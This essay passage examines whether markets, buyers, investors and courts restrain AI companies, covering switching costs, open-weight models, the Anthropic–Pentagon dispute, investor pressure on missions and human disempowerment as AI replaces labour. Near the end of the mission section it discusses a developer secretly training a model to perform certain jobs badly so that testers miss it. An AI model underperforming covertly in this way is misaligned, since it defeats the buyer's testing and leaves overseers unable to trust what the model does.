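The argument that companies selling AI will respect different values to keep their customers assumes that customers can leave. A pupil whose school chose her AI assistant can't, so its maker loses nothing by offending her. The argument also assumes that no single buyer is strong enough to dictate terms, and that ordinary people have money to spend or work to sell.

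### When leaving is expensive

An assistant becomes more useful and harder to replace as it gathers information about its user. Suppose a woman has used one for three years and would need ten hours to give another the same information about her family, her work and the rules of her faith. If she values her time at $20 an hour, switching would cost her $200. A rival worth $5 a month more to her would take 40 months to make up for that. She will probably stay, even if her provider starts to serve people of her faith a little worse.

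When a company sells everyone the same product, new customers protect existing ones. New customers lose nothing by choosing a better assistant, so a company that treats Muslims badly will stop attracting new Muslim customers. Personalisation weakens this protection because the company can be attentive to a Muslim user in her first month but careless in her fourth year, when she has the most to lose by switching.

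A right for users to take their data to a competitor would help. European law gives people this right over data they have provided, but regulators there don't extend it to what a company has inferred about them. Those inferences may be most of what a user would have to rebuild when switching assistants.

Large organisations also find it hard to switch. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's Claude after a dispute over how it could use the model. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

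Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, are less worried about a few firms getting far ahead. They argue that markets governed by democracies are the best arrangement even for the far future, and that early leads tend not to last. Rockefeller's Standard Oil and Carnegie's steel business started far ahead of their rivals, but neither leads its industry today. An owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute. If no substitute emerges, a democracy can break up the company, as the United States did with Standard Oil. They make this argument mainly about resources in space, but it also applies to AI developers.

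Standard Oil lasted 41 years before the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. Drivers who had paid too much for fuel could pay less afterwards, but a small faith whose children kept leaving it for 41 years might no longer exist when competition returned. Standard Oil also had little influence over what its customers believed, whereas people ask AI assistants which products to buy and which candidates to support.

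Open-weight models limit how badly a dominant provider can behave. Suppose the best closed assistant is worth $50 a month to a user and a free open one is worth $35. The closed provider can take up to $15 a month from her, in price or poor treatment, before she would be better off switching, and more if switching is a lot of trouble. If the closed assistant improves until it is worth $75 and the open one doesn't improve, that limit rises to $40. She is better off than before if the provider keeps its price down, but she depends more on its goodwill.

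This protection requires somebody to keep giving away models that are expensive to train. The best free models come from Chinese companies, which may stop releasing them if their government objects or if they decide to charge for them instead. Nobody could recall the copies already in circulation, but those copies would fall further behind with each new closed model.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

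A buyer that has other ways to punish a seller can dictate terms even if it buys little. The clearest example so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons find and kill people without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people on its own, and that surveillance law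 was not written with AI in mind.

The surveillance clause matters most for minorities. Dean Ball explained to Mounk that the American government generally needs a warrant to wiretap a citizen but can often buy personal data from companies and analyse it. Human analysts are expensive, so following most people has never been worth the money. With millions of AI agents, following one more person would cost almost nothing. A government could then watch every member of an unpopular church or mosque without a new law.

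The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

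Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump, who called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon denied wanting either prohibited use. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman had said that month that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

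Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but had justified these much broader penalties with a single four-page memorandum. She also found the Pentagon's conduct hard to reconcile with real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official was still emailing Amodei about a contract and told him they were "very close".

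A federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work that the department considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

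The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. In April, when earlier rulings had split the same way, MeriTalk reported that contractors could still use Claude for other work and that other agencies could still deal with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. As of late November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

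### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

The Pentagon's power over Anthropic came mostly from its influence on other customers. Anthropic's largest agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

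Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI a year, and a government buys $100 million of it. If giving in to a demand from the government would drive away 2 per cent of the other customers, the company would lose about $200 million a year by giving in and $100 million by refusing. Even a company that cared only about money would refuse. Now suppose the government can also order its contractors, who spend $1 billion a year on the company's AI, to stop buying it. Refusing would then cost $1.1 billion, so the same company would give in. A company with a mission would refuse only if its principle was worth more than about $900 million a year to it.

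These events give some support to Steuart's hope that a complicated economy would restrain rulers. The government needed what Anthropic made, and by April officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports cited in the California case, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were already deploying it. But the government's need didn't prevent the ban, and Anthropic had to rely on the courts to limit it. In a country without independent courts, a company's only protection would have been its usefulness to the government.

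A government can also influence models without punishing anyone. In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of these models, so it defines neutrality partly by what one side objects to. The contracts must require a supplier that breaks these rules to pay for removing its model.

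*Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) reports that the order led to federal purchasing rules, a similar bill in Congress and a bill that passed Iowa's lower house. It argues that the US Constitution gives the government much more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. A law requiring every developer's value document to forbid "wokeness" would probably fail in court, because it would force companies to publish opinions they don't hold. But the government can refuse to buy a model whose value document it dislikes.

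That distinction protects other customers only if the government gets its own model. Anthropic built separate models, called Claude Gov, for national-security work. But a developer that finds it cheaper to train one model for everybody may train it to the government's specification, and a parent asking about her child's upbringing will get answers that a federal agency approved. No law requires the developer to give those answers, so the parent has nothing to challenge in court.

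### Would a company without a mission have refused?

Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping the two restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values". Hegseth's remark about other suppliers suggests that companies with less interest in a mission would have given way sooner. But OpenAI, which signed an agreement the same day, is also a public benefit corporation with a mission, so this is a comparison between two companies with missions. Anthropic had also compromised a good deal, since its terms for the Pentagon already permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence.

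A company might also have purely commercial reasons to resist. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that several trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Even a software company without a mission would not want a government to be able to ban it for disagreeing in public. Still, the associations only had to pay for lawyers, while Anthropic risked much of its business. The dispute is some evidence that a mission makes a company harder to intimidate, but it is only one case, and the other developers did not publicly face the same ultimatum.

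Whether the public should want a company to resist an elected government is a separate question. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that such control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Mounk thinks there is no good answer. He fears both a government that can use AI to watch its citizens and private individuals who control technology that a country's safety depends on.

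The facts in the California case make Anthropic look less like a rival government than Hegseth suggested. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it couldn't change or shut down a model after delivering it. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On that evidence, Anthropic was refusing to take part in uses it objected to, more than trying to stop others from taking part.

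Anthropic's position would be more like a veto if a disputed claim by Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is true. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception. A commander who had to call a company during an operation would lose some authority to it. Refusing to sell would also amount to a veto if Anthropic were the only company with a capable enough model, so competition among developers makes it safer for any one of them to have principles.

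Katsas's worry about hidden design is harder to answer. A company could train a model to do certain jobs badly without telling the buyer. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but testers can miss a weakness they don't know to look for. If a company refuses openly, voters and courts can judge whether it was right, which they couldn't do if it sabotaged the model in secret, even for a good cause. A company with harsher ideals than Anthropic's could also use the same independence to defend them.

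### What investors do to a mission

Training advanced AI costs more than donors usually give, so mission-driven developers need investors. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual company structures to keep investors from taking over the mission. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that such structures work well, because people without formal control can still influence a company that depends on what they supply.

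In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within a week. A board that values its mission may give way even if nobody bribes or deceives it, because it can't pursue the mission through a company that has collapsed.

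OpenAI had also capped how much investors could earn. Weiss argues that caps do little to restrain large technology companies, which often invest for other reasons, such as early access to new technology. For example, a company that sells computing power might invest $1 billion in a developer under a strict cap, then earn $5 billion by renting data centres to that developer, so it still gains if the developer grows as fast as possible. Caps can also make investors more cautious about money and less patient with safety work that pays off only later.

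Weiss adds that outside trustees may be sincere but poorly informed. A trustee who cares about religious minorities might never hear that a change to preference training had removed most of the religious replies. The engineers who made the change would know, but they might not think it worth mentioning.

In April 2025, critics including three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from loosening its structure. That October, OpenAI completed a revised plan that turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps. The nonprofit kept roughly a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the directors. By Weiss's reasoning, losing the caps mattered little, and the directors' independence depends less on who appoints them than on who supplies OpenAI's money, computing power and staff.

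Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in the largest initial offering on record. It raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, so its dispute with the Pentagon evidently hadn't ruined it. The trust described earlier can still elect most of the board. But now that the company is listed, employees can see every day how a dispute affects the value of their shares. An employee with $2 million in shares loses $200,000 if a confrontation with a government cuts the price by a tenth. OpenAI's employees had the power to overrule their board in 2023, and Anthropic's might one day use similar power to ask for a settlement with a government.

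Some investors do support a mission. Omidyar Network and several others signed an appeals court brief supporting Anthropic, though many of the signatories choose investments partly for social reasons. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms nine months before its shares began trading, so nobody yet knows whether it would do the same as a listed company.

### Merchants with the passions of princes

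A founder who keeps control can protect a mission from investors, but then the founder's own passions matter more. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, revisits Hirschman's history. It accepts that the pursuit of gain calmed rulers for a while and that bond markets still restrain governments, but it argues that the greatest merchants then became "princes with all the undisciplined passions of old".

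The essay doesn't explain in detail how this happened, but part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that a newspaper owner who indulges his own politics gives up a good deal of profit. That strongly deters a family that lives on the profits, but an owner with $500 billion could lose $5 billion a year on a cause for a century. Some owners of AI companies wouldn't miss the money, so the desire for profit wouldn't restrain them. Musk's attempts to change Grok's politics fit this pattern.

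The essay begins with Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, asking whether markets will go on disciplining the state or the state will discipline markets. The essay leans towards markets in the United States, because companies adopt AI faster than governments do, and towards the state in China and Europe. The Pentagon dispute fits its view of the United States badly, since the government came close to crippling a large company and a judge did more than investors to stop it. The essay also quotes the economist Bill Janeway, who offers a better account. He observes that people who dominate either business or politics try to extend their power into the other, and that those who lose in one turn to the other for help.

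Danzig also sees markets, bureaucracies and intelligent machines as alike. All of them reduce a complicated world to narrow inputs, such as prices or entries on a form, and people at first defended each of them as free of values. Danzig warns against hoping that AI's rationality will restrain rulers better than slow and corruptible democracies do. Many people once had the same hope for commerce, and the rise of merchant princes showed that they were wrong.

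### When people have nothing to sell

Even powerful companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could change without any AI seizing power or disobeying anyone. If AI can do the work more cheaply, a company that insists on human managers will lose business to one that doesn't. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to keep its citizens content, as is true of some oil-rich states today. Each loss of influence makes the others harder to resist, because people who earn less also have less political influence.

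Barnett relied on competition to make developers serve the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the same competition could lead companies to serve the public less, because they serve whoever has the money, and that might increasingly be other companies run by AI.

The history of persecuted minorities gives some reason to take this seriously. Muslim shippers in India's ports and Jewish moneylenders in Germany were safer while their neighbours couldn't do the same work. An AI that could do everybody's work would remove this protection from every group at once.

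Goldstein and Salib reply that people have made such predictions before. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, including falling wages and concentrated wealth, and concluded that it was heading for a crisis. Instead, wages rose and democracies built welfare states. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have guessed that a coal miner's descendants would work as ultrasound technicians. Goldstein and Salib don't claim to know what will replace today's jobs, but they argue that markets and elections are good ways to find answers that nobody can predict.

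This comparison's weak point is that nineteenth-century factories needed workers. Machines made an hour of labour more productive, and workers could strike for a share of the gain. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers instead to horses, which lost their jobs to engines and didn't find new ones. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. But people, unlike horses, can own shares in the companies that make the machines or vote for a pension.

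People might still find paid work even if AI were better at all of it. Suppose an AI does in one hour what takes a person ten. If an hour of AI costs $1, nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents an hour for that work. If computing power is so scarce that other uses push the price to $500, a person could earn up to $50 an hour. Human wages would then depend heavily on how quickly companies can build data centres. People may also keep paying for some services because a person provides them, such as leading prayers or sitting with the dying.

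People could lose influence as wages fall, even if they don't become poorer in absolute terms. The table shows the income of a hypothetical religious minority that makes up a tenth of the population, earns a tenth of all wages and owns 2 per cent of the capital, before and after AI triples the economy and reduces wages from 60 per cent of total income to 5 per cent. In the last row, the government taxes all income at 20 per cent and shares the proceeds equally.

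| | Total income | Minority's income | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 6.8 | 6.8% |
| After AI | 300 | 7.2 | 2.4% |
| After AI, with the tax | 300 | 11.8 | 3.9% |

With the tax, the minority is much richer than before and can easily pay for a religious school or an assistant that knows its texts. Goldstein and Salib's confidence in markets and redistribution looks reasonable for goods like these. But the minority's share of all spending is smaller, which matters when it has to outbid other people. Members of a congregation who need to live within walking distance of their synagogue could be priced out of the neighbourhood, even though they can afford more of almost everything else.

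Goldstein and Salib value markets partly because buying and selling reveal knowledge that people can't easily put into words. No planner could ask every household what it needs, but each household reveals some of its needs through what it buys. This is a strong argument for letting minorities shop for themselves instead of having an official or an AI decide for them. But purchases reveal only the needs that people can pay to meet, so sellers learn nothing this way about what a family without money needs.

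The disagreement therefore comes down to whether voters could keep a tax like the one in the table. Goldstein and Salib argue that democracy lets a society commit itself to sharing wealth peacefully, which makes revolution less likely. In the past, the wealthy had reason to accept this bargain because workers could stop the factories and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI runs the factories and guards the streets, the majority will still have votes, with whatever protection the law gives those votes, but it will no longer be able to make those threats. Goldstein and Salib accept that institutions may need radical changes, for instance to stop someone from winning elections by copying AI voters. They are probably right that repairing democracy is better than replacing it, but the repairs would have to happen while people still had the power to insist on them.

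A minority would depend on the majority as well as on the owners of AI. A government that pays everybody's income can attach conditions to it, as governments have often done with welfare. It might require parents to send their children to an approved school, and a family with no wages would find that hard to refuse. Communities that produce much of what they need, as some Amish farmers do, would be less exposed. But they need land for their children to farm, and they would have to bid for it against people whose incomes came from AI.
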